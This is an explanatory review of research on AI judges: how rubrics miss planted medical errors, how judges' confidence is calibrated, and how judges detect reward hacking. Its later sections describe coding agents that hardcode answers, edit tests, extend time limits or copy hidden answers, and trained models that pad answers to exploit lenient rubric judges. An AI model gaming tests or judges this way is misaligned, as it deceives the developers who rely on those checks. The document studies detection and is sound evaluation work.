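| Wrong diagnosis | 78% |
| Unneeded advice to seek urgent care | 72% |
| Failure to ask for necessary information | 56% |
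| Invented study or statistic | 50% |

Each figure comes from only 18 reviews, so small differences mean little. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection, and both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. Reviewers disagreed more about invented evidence. One altered answer attached a fictional registry study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to surgery.

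On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. HealthBench's rubrics did best, at 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered answer. HealthBench Professional was close to chance. On HealthBench, the original won most of the pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error.

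Wrong dosages and cut-offs, which every reviewer called serious, were among the errors that affected scores least. Physicians can anticipate some failures when they write a rubric, but they can't list every number that an answer might get wrong. For a patient with chest pain, they'll probably include a criterion about seeking urgent care, which catches an answer that recommends waiting.

A stronger judge doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers rescored a large set of altered HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result. If no criterion concerns the dose, a judge that notices a hundredfold overdose can't reflect it in the score. HealthBench Professional averages only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench, which probably helps explain its higher share of ties. But adding criteria doesn't help if they don't concern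 the altered fact.

The main comparison did not include a bare prompt, so these results don't show that the judges would have caught more errors without a rubric. A judge with a bare prompt can object to any error it recognises, but it might also overlook the dose or raise more false alarms.

### Facts in the rubric

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues varied how specific the criteria were. They used 490 questions from MedHallu, which pairs correct medical answers with plausible invented ones. The table shows the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, again counting ties as half.

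| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 12 general criteria for every question | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| About 8 criteria written for each question, phrased as general principles | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| About 29 criteria written for each question, mostly specific facts | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Specific facts helped the weakest judge, Qwen3-14B, most. It scored 0.20 higher with them than with the general criteria, while GPT-4.1 scored only 0.03 higher, presumably because it had already learned many of the facts. But on the pairs hardest to tell apart, GPT-4.1 improved much more, from 0.64 to 0.79. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubrics, its score on those pairs fell to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

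A rubric written for the question isn't necessarily better than a general one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 with the 12 general criteria but 0.67 with the criteria phrased as principles. One likely reason is that the general rubric had the judge directly assess whether the answer was medically accurate, which a knowledgeable judge can often decide. Tailored criteria about other qualities may have given accuracy less weight.

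The specific rubrics also had an unusual advantage, because the models that wrote them could read most of the abstract of the paper that the correct answer came from. On the hardest pairs, a small model that only checked whether this text supported each answer did nearly as well as the judges with the full rubrics. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the relevant facts, which a reference answer or source would also supply, rather than from the rubric format.

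### Looking for known errors, and checking every claim

A developer who knows which errors to expect can add criteria for them. Farrow and colleagues added criteria for all 13 kinds of error and retested some of the HealthBench answers. The judge now caught 91% of the invented evidence, 86% of the unneeded advice to seek urgent care, and 62% of the treatments that contradicted the evidence.

These rates are probably higher than a developer would get in practice, because the researchers wrote the criteria for errors they had planted themselves. The judge also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended, so some of the 91% may come from a general tendency to flag citations. Telling a judge to look for invented studies doesn't give it a way to check whether a study exists.

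The researchers then tried to catch errors that no criterion covered. They took 380 HealthBench pairs in which both versions had received the same rubric score, and had a model split each answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and flag those that the evidence didn't support. The model extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did especially well on dosage errors, invented evidence and unsupported extra diagnoses.

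But the same procedure flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. If it flags the planted error independently of the other claims, about 90% of the altered answers would have at least one flag. A team that reviewed every flagged answer would catch most of the planted errors but would also have to read more than half of the originals.

Not all of those flags are false alarms. No one had verified that o3's original answers were free of errors, and in Selvam and Ghosh's study, most of the apparent false alarms that a person checked were valid objections.

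### Specific criteria leave gaps

More specific criteria help judges catch the errors they cover, but other errors can still get through. The shop could ask whether a reply gives 14 days as the limit for opened headphones. A judge could easily check this, but would still pass a reply that gives the right limit and invents a free collection service. The criterion "Does the reply contain any false statement about our services?" covers both errors, but the judge can apply it only if it knows what the shop offers. On HealthBench, criteria written for one question separated original from altered answers somewhat better than general criteria (0.61 against 0.54), but neither kind did well.

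Generating more criteria could fill some of the gaps, but someone has to decide which ones to keep. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this problem in business and legal reviews, such as checking a supplier's contract before signing it. They built a system that reads the task and its documents and proposes criteria, and tested it on four tasks, each with 58 to 73 criteria already written by experts.

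The system proposed 336 to 478 criteria per task, which together covered 88% of the experts' criteria on average. The best 60 of these proposals would also have covered 88%, but the 60 the system chose without seeing the experts' rubric covered only 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the system's failure to recognize which of its proposals were important.

Much of this failure comes from the selection method. It favours criteria that resemble many others in the pool, so it tends to pick several versions of the same common requirement. An unusual requirement, such as reconciling two figures in different documents, ranks low because few other criteria resemble it. Rubrics that the same model wrote in a single request covered about 78% of the experts' criteria, averaged over the three types of task, although those rubrics may have contained more than 60 items. The 35% is therefore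 mainly evidence against this selection method, and another method might do much better.

Searching the documents in new ways, either by going through a contract provision by provision or by following one name across several documents, raised coverage by 9 or 10 percentage points. Generating more criteria with the existing methods added at most 1.5 points. Karkehabadi and colleagues used a model to decide whether two criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

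Keeping every criterion would avoid the selection problem, but each extra criterion is another chance for a false alarm, as with the shop's twelve-item checklist.

### Cheating by coding agents

Coding agents can pass a test without doing the task, for example by storing the expected answers in the program or editing the test. Developers use AI judges to look for this form of reward hacking. The code usually looks complete and scores well, so the hack can be a subtle failure in the same sense as a wrong dosage.

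Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, report nearly perfect detection of cheating by coding agents. They gave the agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the tests. The judge received the problem and the final program. Its prompt described five kinds of cheating, such as reading the test file or storing answers to known inputs, and distinguished them from shortcuts that might be legitimate. The judge had to work through four questions before giving its verdict.

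On problems with clear requirements and correct tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors when judging programs written by two of the agents. GPT-5 caught every cheat and raised one false alarm. But according to the researchers' breakdown of the agents' behaviour, only four of these programs were cheats. A judge that caught 70% of cheats would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Also, people mainly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would usually count as an honest solution.

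The researchers gave all the judges the same prompt and didn't try a plain one, so the results don't show how much the instructions helped. The instructions weren't enough on their own, since GPT-3.5 Turbo received them and still missed all four cheats.

Judges made more errors on nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected some correct answers. GPT-5 missed two cheats in this group, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the tests, so code written to produce the test's wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake. The missing information probably mattered more here than the wording of the prompt.

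*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports that detection of cheating was much weaker on longer records. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, and the agent cheats in 268 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the cheating gradual and hard to spot, and software engineers checked them. In one conversation, the agent is supposed to speed up a slow program but extends the time limit instead.

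When GPT-5.2 judged conversations one at a time, its "detection rate" was 45%. This figure is a macro-F1 score, like those in the debate study, not the share of cheats the judge caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on the benchmark's mix of cases. Many combinations of errors would produce a score of about 45%. For example, a judge would get that score if it caught only 12% of the cheats but raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly like this when it judged conversations one at a time, raising no false alarms but missing most of the cheating.

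Showing judges ten conversations together raised GPT-5.2's score to 63% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 34 percentage points. Deshpande and colleagues believe that comparison with honest work helps a judge recognise cheating, and judges identified the type of cheating better when more of the group was honest. But seeing a group may also make a judge more willing to flag cheating, which alone could raise its macro-F1 considerably if it had been missing most cheats. The researchers would need to report misses and false alarms separately to show which happened.

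The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to learn why the judges missed cheats. Judges often accepted a cheat because the user in the conversation had accepted it, or because the agent had been open about what it was doing. They also treated deliberately poor solutions as ordinary bad engineering. The researchers suspected that the prompt had defined cheating too vaguely, so they repeated the analysis with a more directed prompt, but the judges still made this mistake. The researchers give no figures for the repeat, so the new prompt may have helped slightly.

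This blind spot may partly reflect disagreement about where bad engineering ends and cheating begins. The engineers who checked the conversations also rejected more of them in subjective categories, such as code written to satisfy a complexity limit. A more directed prompt can include an instruction to look harder for bad intentions, but the same poor code could come from an agent that was cheating or from one that couldn't do better.

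### When the agent's record isn't enough

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result. The researchers collected 456 agent runs on three public benchmarks, and human annotators decided which involved cheating. In one test, a model (apparently Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used throughout) had to label a sample of these runs. It saw the task, the record of the agent's actions and the official result, but not the benchmark's internal logs, which show details such as the files the scoring program had read.

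The model was right only 36% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an agent's record alone doesn't contain enough information to detect cheating reliably.

Missing information can't fully explain this result, because a judge with no useful information could guess and be right about half the time. This judge was right only 36% of the time. The error rates suggest that the sample contained 40 cheating and 40 honest runs. If so, and if the runs were independent, guessing would produce a score this low only about 1% of the time.

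Something must therefore have made honest runs look worse than cheating ones. The judge and the annotators may have defined cheating differently. Benchmarks differ, for example, on whether to count an attempt to cheat that fails, or one that the agent abandons before solving the task honestly. The sample may also have included many honest runs that looked suspicious. The researchers don't explain the below-chance accuracy, so it is weak evidence about how judges would perform on other runs.

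Their full system, which records what happens inside the benchmark and sends selected evidence to several specialised AI judges, did much better. It gave verdicts on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as errors, its accuracy was 84%. The difference between 36% and 96% doesn't measure the value of the extra evidence alone, because the full system was tested on a different set of runs and also analysed each task for weaknesses in advance.

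Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap between these studies. A contest solution is usually a short program in which stored answers are visible. The conversations in TRACE average 26 turns, and the cheating in them is deliberately subtle. Gabor and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, on which judges were much worse at detecting cheating in real software projects than in contest problems. METR, an independent evaluator, had the same miss rate as Gabor and colleagues (16.7%) on more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6% instead of 1%.

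The judges' instructions also differed. The EvilGenie prompt described the kinds of cheating to look for, while the judges in TRACE never saw the benchmark's list of 54 kinds. Seeing the full list might have helped them, but no one gave the same judge the same runs with and without it, so we can't separate the effect of the instructions from the difficulty of the tasks.

Missing evidence can't explain most of the failures in TRACE, because the judges saw the whole conversation. In other cases, though, it can make cheating undetectable. In one BenchShield task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent did this from the records, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them into the required format. Both got full marks. A judge that saw only the submitted files would have no reliable way to tell which agent had cheated, however carefully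 a developer worded its instructions.

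## Do instructions make a judge's confidence more reliable?

A judge that can't see the evidence of cheating, or doesn't know the right dose of a drug, will make mistakes however carefully a developer words the prompt. It could still be useful if it reported low confidence in those cases. The developer could then accept the confident verdicts automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

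This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, 70% of the time when it states 70%, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each band with the share of verdicts that were right:

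ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b, N is the total, acc_b is the share that were right and conf_b is the average confidence. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 70%, of which 65 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. The bands are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.10. If a person checks only the verdicts with confidence below 90%, the developer would expect about 5 errors among the 100 unchecked verdicts, but there would be 20.

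A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check. If a judge is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong verdicts have the same confidence. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE and AUROC differ in much the same way as a judge's threshold and its discrimination. Lowering every confidence figure can improve an overconfident judge's ECE without making its mistakes easier to find.

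### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for a number along with its verdict. A developer can also read the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" when it wrote the verdict, or repeat the judgment several times and use the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. A fourth way is to use a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from the judge's internal activity whether the verdict is right.

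*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three methods with 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. Most of the judges were overconfident. The table shows some of the results. Those for repetition are based on ten runs per pair.

| Judge | Accuracy when asked for confidence | ECE, asking | ECE, repeating |
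|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.118 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.349 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 0.310 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.471 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.689 |

For 9 of the 14 judges, estimating confidence by repeating the judgment gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than asking the judge how confident it was, probably because a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

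The largest errors are suspicious because Mistral-Nemo chose the right response from a pair only 20% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers don't explain this. They may have shown each pair in both orders and marked the judge wrong if it changed its choice, which would exaggerate overconfidence. The eight judges that were right more than half the time still had a high ECE, from 0.12 to 0.33, when asked for their confidence.

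Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met individual rubric items. Asking the models for their confidence gave an average expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for confidence based on five repetitions and 0.235 for token probabilities. The models were right roughly 70% to 78% of the time, yet 86% of the confidence figures from asking and token probabilities were above 80%. A developer who used these figures and sent only verdicts below 80% confidence to a person would therefore leave most verdicts unchecked.

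Even a well-chosen confidence cut-off helped only sometimes. A developer using the larger models could have automated about 31% of verdicts on one dataset but only 4% on another while keeping those verdicts at least 90% accurate.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on 4,000 judgments with known answers. This table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of their judges on two test sets not used in training.

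| Judge and test set | Asking | Repeating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were better on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench, an easier set on which these two judges were right about 89% and 94% of the time. High stated confidence happened to be justified there, while the probes' estimates remained conservative.

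The probes mostly corrected the level of confidence. For six of seven judges on JudgeBench, their AUROC was within 2.5 percentage points of the AUROC from asking the judge for its confidence, so they were hardly better at showing which verdicts to check. A probe also requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most closed models.

### What happens when the prompt changes

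Few experiments seem to both vary a judge's instructions and measure its calibration. Radharapu and colleagues did so with four Llama judges, two of which had extra training as judges. They told the judges to express uncertainty in their reasoning whenever they weren't entirely sure of the verdict. The table shows the Kuiper statistic, another measure of calibration error, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

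| Judge | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 0.200 | 0.162 |
| Llama 8B | 0.203 | 0.143 |
| Llama 8B, trained as a judge | 0.171 | 0.185 |

Three of the four judges improved, and the same three improved when the scale ran from 0 to 1. But the prompts also defined confidence differently, one as how likely the answer was to be correct and the other as how confident the judge was. The invitation to express doubt may therefore not explain the whole difference. For the two 8B judges, switching from the 0–1 scale to the 0–100 scale reduced the error by about 0.04 to 0.08, so the choice of scale can matter as much as the instruction.

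Tian and colleagues tested something closer to a critique prompt, showing a judge the verdicts, confidence figures and explanations of several other judges before it decided. ECE fell for 10 of 12 judges (from 0.118 to 0.064 for Qwen3-235B, for example) but rose for GPT-4o, from 0.393 to 0.441. Much of the improvement came from the judges being right more often. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points while its ECE fell by only 9, which suggests it also became more confident.

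A reference answer could improve calibration in the same way. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues on single-answer questions, providing one raised the judge's accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%. If the judge had stated 95% confidence every time, its ECE would have fallen from about 0.31 to 0.03, although its confidence would still have been the same for right and wrong verdicts. A false reference could worsen calibration by lowering accuracy while confidence stayed high. These are inferences from accuracy, since the researchers didn't test calibration.

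The evidence on rubrics is also indirect. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found no feature of their rubric items that significantly affected calibration, but they compared existing items and did not rewrite any. *RubricRefine* (2026) uses the share of rubric points an output earns as its confidence score. On a set of tool-use tasks, this gave an ECE of 0.115 with GPT-4.1. A rubric score can be a reasonable guide to whether an output is correct, but this result doesn't show that adding a rubric improves a judge's calibration.

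*CritiCal* (2025) reports that training models on critiques made their stated confidence more reliable than having them criticise themselves did. Those models were answering questions, so the result may not apply to judges.

### Giving unsteady verdicts less weight

A developer can also estimate how uncertain each rubric verdict is and give the uncertain ones less weight. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the judge assess each criterion under six paraphrases of the prompt. If the judge answers "yes" under five and "no" under one, the verdict is "yes", and its distance from a unanimous "yes" is 1/6.

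To learn how much such a split matters, the researchers ran the six prompts on about 2,000 criteria with known answers. They recorded how far each vote was from the correct answer, from 0 if all six verdicts were right to 1 if all six were wrong. A new verdict with distance d then gets this weight:

w = (1 + number of known cases with distance d or more) / (number of known cases + 1)

Suppose 400 of 2,000 known cases have a distance of 1/6 or more. A five-to-one verdict then gets a weight of 401/2,001, or about 0.20. A unanimous verdict always gets a weight of 1. The program scales the weights for a response so that they add up to 1, then sums the weights of the criteria that the response meets.

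This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantees hold as long as new cases resemble the known ones. Here, at most 10% of new verdicts will both be correct and have an unscaled weight of 0.1 or less, and the same holds for any other percentage. This limits how often correct verdicts get low weights, but it doesn't ensure that wrong verdicts do. For example, if a judge gives the same wrong verdict under all six paraphrases, that verdict gets full weight.

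The researchers tested the method with three recent judges on five sets of response pairs. In all 15 combinations of judge and set, it gave the better response the higher score more often than equal weights did, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on ResearchQA, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 69.8%. Taking the majority verdict from the six prompts with equal weights reached only 64.5%, so most of that gain came from the weighting. The test checked whether the judges' scores separated better responses from worse ones, so the results are evidence of better discrimination, but they don't measure calibration.

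The weights couldn't compensate for bad criteria. With equal weights, Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy on RubricBench was 79.1% using human-checked rubrics but 53.8% using model-written ones. Weighting the criteria in the model-written rubrics raised accuracy only to 55.1%.

### Why agreement between judges doesn't prove them right

Another option is to drop criteria on which judges disagree. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimated how consistently several judges could apply each criterion:

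q = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + outputs judged)

If the judges agree on eight of ten outputs, q is 9/12, or 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.80, the method drops that criterion.

On JudgmentBench, the legal benchmark, this method raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. It only removed the criteria that the judges disagreed about, and didn't make the judges more accurate on any criterion. Some of the removed criteria may be the ones that a subtle failure would violate. The judges also remained more lenient than people, giving positive verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% in the human labels.

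For two sets of financial criteria, q correlated at 0.56 to 0.59 with how well the judges matched the reference labels, which came from another language model. For the legal criteria, which had human labels, the correlation was only 0.13. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differ, but it suggests that agreement between judges predicts another model's labels better than it predicts human labels.

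Judges can also share confident mistakes. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors it was most confident about. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that about 96% of other judges' verdicts on those cases repeated Jev's error. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that using Jev first and passing on its doubtful cases saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

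### Corrections that fail on a new task

Developers can also correct confidence figures after the judge produces them. Temperature scaling converts each figure to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. With T = 2, 95% confidence becomes 81% and 70% becomes 60%. In the example with 200 verdicts, this would reduce the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.03. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Neither method normally changes which verdicts have the lowest confidence.

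Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Thirteen judges estimated the probability that answers were correct on eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. Of the 1,176 transfers between tasks, the table covers the 448 in the main test, which used eight small open judges. A transfer counts as harmful if it increased the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not.

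| Correction | Where the labels came from | Harmful transfers | ECE on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | Not applicable | 0.39 |
| Platt scaling | Another task | 34% | 0.37 |
| Temperature scaling | Another task | 13% | 0.28 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 9% | 0.25 |

Using 16 labelled answers from the new task gave the best result, but an ECE of 0.25 is still large. Each test used only 24 answers, and random variation in such small samples inflates ECE, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the ECE values themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model tested, showed a similar pattern. Platt scaling made its probabilities worse on average when fitted on another task, but never made them worse when fitted on 16 answers from the new task.

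The difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks was a poor predictor of whether a correction by Platt scaling would fail. Its correlation with the correction's effect was only 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another, and neither was clearly different from zero.

Afrin and Shihab tested paraphrases of their prompt but didn't add a rubric or a reference answer. Adding either can change a judge's accuracy, and perhaps its stated confidence, as much as a new task can. A developer who changes this guidance should therefore probably refit the correction on labelled cases judged with the new prompt.

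## Do written criteria make a judge harder to manipulate?

Most of the experiments so far used outputs from models that could not adapt to the judge. In training, a model learns from the judge's verdicts and gradually produces more of whatever the judge accepts. A mistake that appears in one output in a hundred at the start can spread to most of them if the judge rewards it.

Written criteria might make this kind of manipulation harder. Length or a confident tone can sway a judge that only has to decide whether an answer is good, while a criterion such as "Does the reply give the 14-day limit?" gives the judge something specific to check. But criteria also give the model being judged a fixed list to meet, and it may find ways to meet them without giving better answers.

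### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem at the company Scale AI. They turned a judge's verdicts into a reward with this formula:

R = [Σ₊ wₖ · gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| · (1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion k holds for the answer and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe virtues, and the second covers those with negative weights, which describe faults. An answer earns credit for each virtue it has and each fault it avoids, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

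Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each of the form "mentions X". A short, accurate answer meets three of them. A padded answer meets all five but makes false claims. The table shows each answer's reward under this rubric, and then with an added penalty of weight 5 for false claims.

| Rubric and judge | Short, accurate answer | Padded answer with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Five "mentions X" criteria | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
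| With the penalty | (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8 | (5 + 0)/10 = 0.5 |
| With the penalty, but the judge overlooks the false claims | (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8 | (5 + 5)/10 = 1.0 |

The penalty reverses the order only if the judge notices the false claims. Suppose the judge applies it to a share H of padded answers like this one and, by mistake, to a share F of short, accurate ones. The short answer then scores higher on average only if H − F is greater than 0.4. A stricter prompt doesn't help if it raises H and F equally. Doubling the penalty's weight lowers the required difference to 0.2, but no weight is enough if the judge can't tell the two kinds of answer apart.

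The studies in this section mostly train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely. Because only differences within the group matter, the exact formula for the reward often has no effect on training. HealthBench's formula, which subtracts penalties and divides by the positive points alone, would give the two answers 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, but GRPO would train the model the same way with either formula.

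### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement came from the judges, not the criteria.

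On answers from before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Its errors were mostly lenient. In science, it credited 19.8% of all criteria when the panel had rejected them, and rejected 4.4% when the panel had credited them.

The researchers measured hacking with what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 200 points and all three members reject criteria worth 80, the rate is 40%.

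| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the HealthBench score, but the model lost about a fifth of its best gain. With the strong judge, it finished at 0.316 on HealthBench. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent exploitation.

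The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level. A judge whose verdicts vary at random will sometimes switch from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes", which counts as exploitation even if the model has learned nothing. Real improvements also become rarer late in training, so errors make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. Both effects should have applied to the strong judge too, but its rate didn't rise.

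The panel can also be wrong. When the researchers compared the judges with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did (a macro-F1 of 80.2, against 79.7 to 80.9). Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, which is closer to the others than you would expect from its agreement with the panel.

### How judges credit what isn't there

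The four main runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each error, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented and all use the criterion "States that the limit is 14 days because the customer opened the box."

| Error | Share of cases | A reply that the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
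| The judge accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36% | "The limit is 14 days." |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 35% | "Since you've opened the box, you have less time." |
| The judge checks only the general topic or a related idea | 29% | "Our returns policy has time limits." |

Peng and colleagues found similar mistakes outside training. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The prompt told judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, except for lists of examples, yet the most common mistake was accepting a criterion that was only partly met.

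*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. The researchers then took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Deleting the required content had surprisingly little effect, although GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left part of it in place.

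Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. Models trained with this method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, than models trained on ordinary verdicts. The method also revises the rubric and its weights during training and adds a separate test of whether the answer contains key facts, so these gains don't measure the effect of the three scores alone.

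### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A strong judge may apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the one trained on the strong judge's verdicts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

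| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers resemble the padded answer in the example. They grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to avoiding faults.

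The judges without the rubric had criteria too, so their verdict isn't obviously the better one. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table, two of which, conciseness and relevance, favour short answers. It also included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The reversal is therefore partly due to a change of criteria.

The factual correctness rating depended on the number of false claims, which also counts against long answers. In a separate analysis, answers that met more of the rubric contained more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was no higher. Extra false claims can still harm a patient, but a higher count doesn't show that the model's claims had become more likely to be false.

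The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults. Among pairs with a clear majority on both comparisons, the panel without the rubric preferred the original model in 57%. The average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

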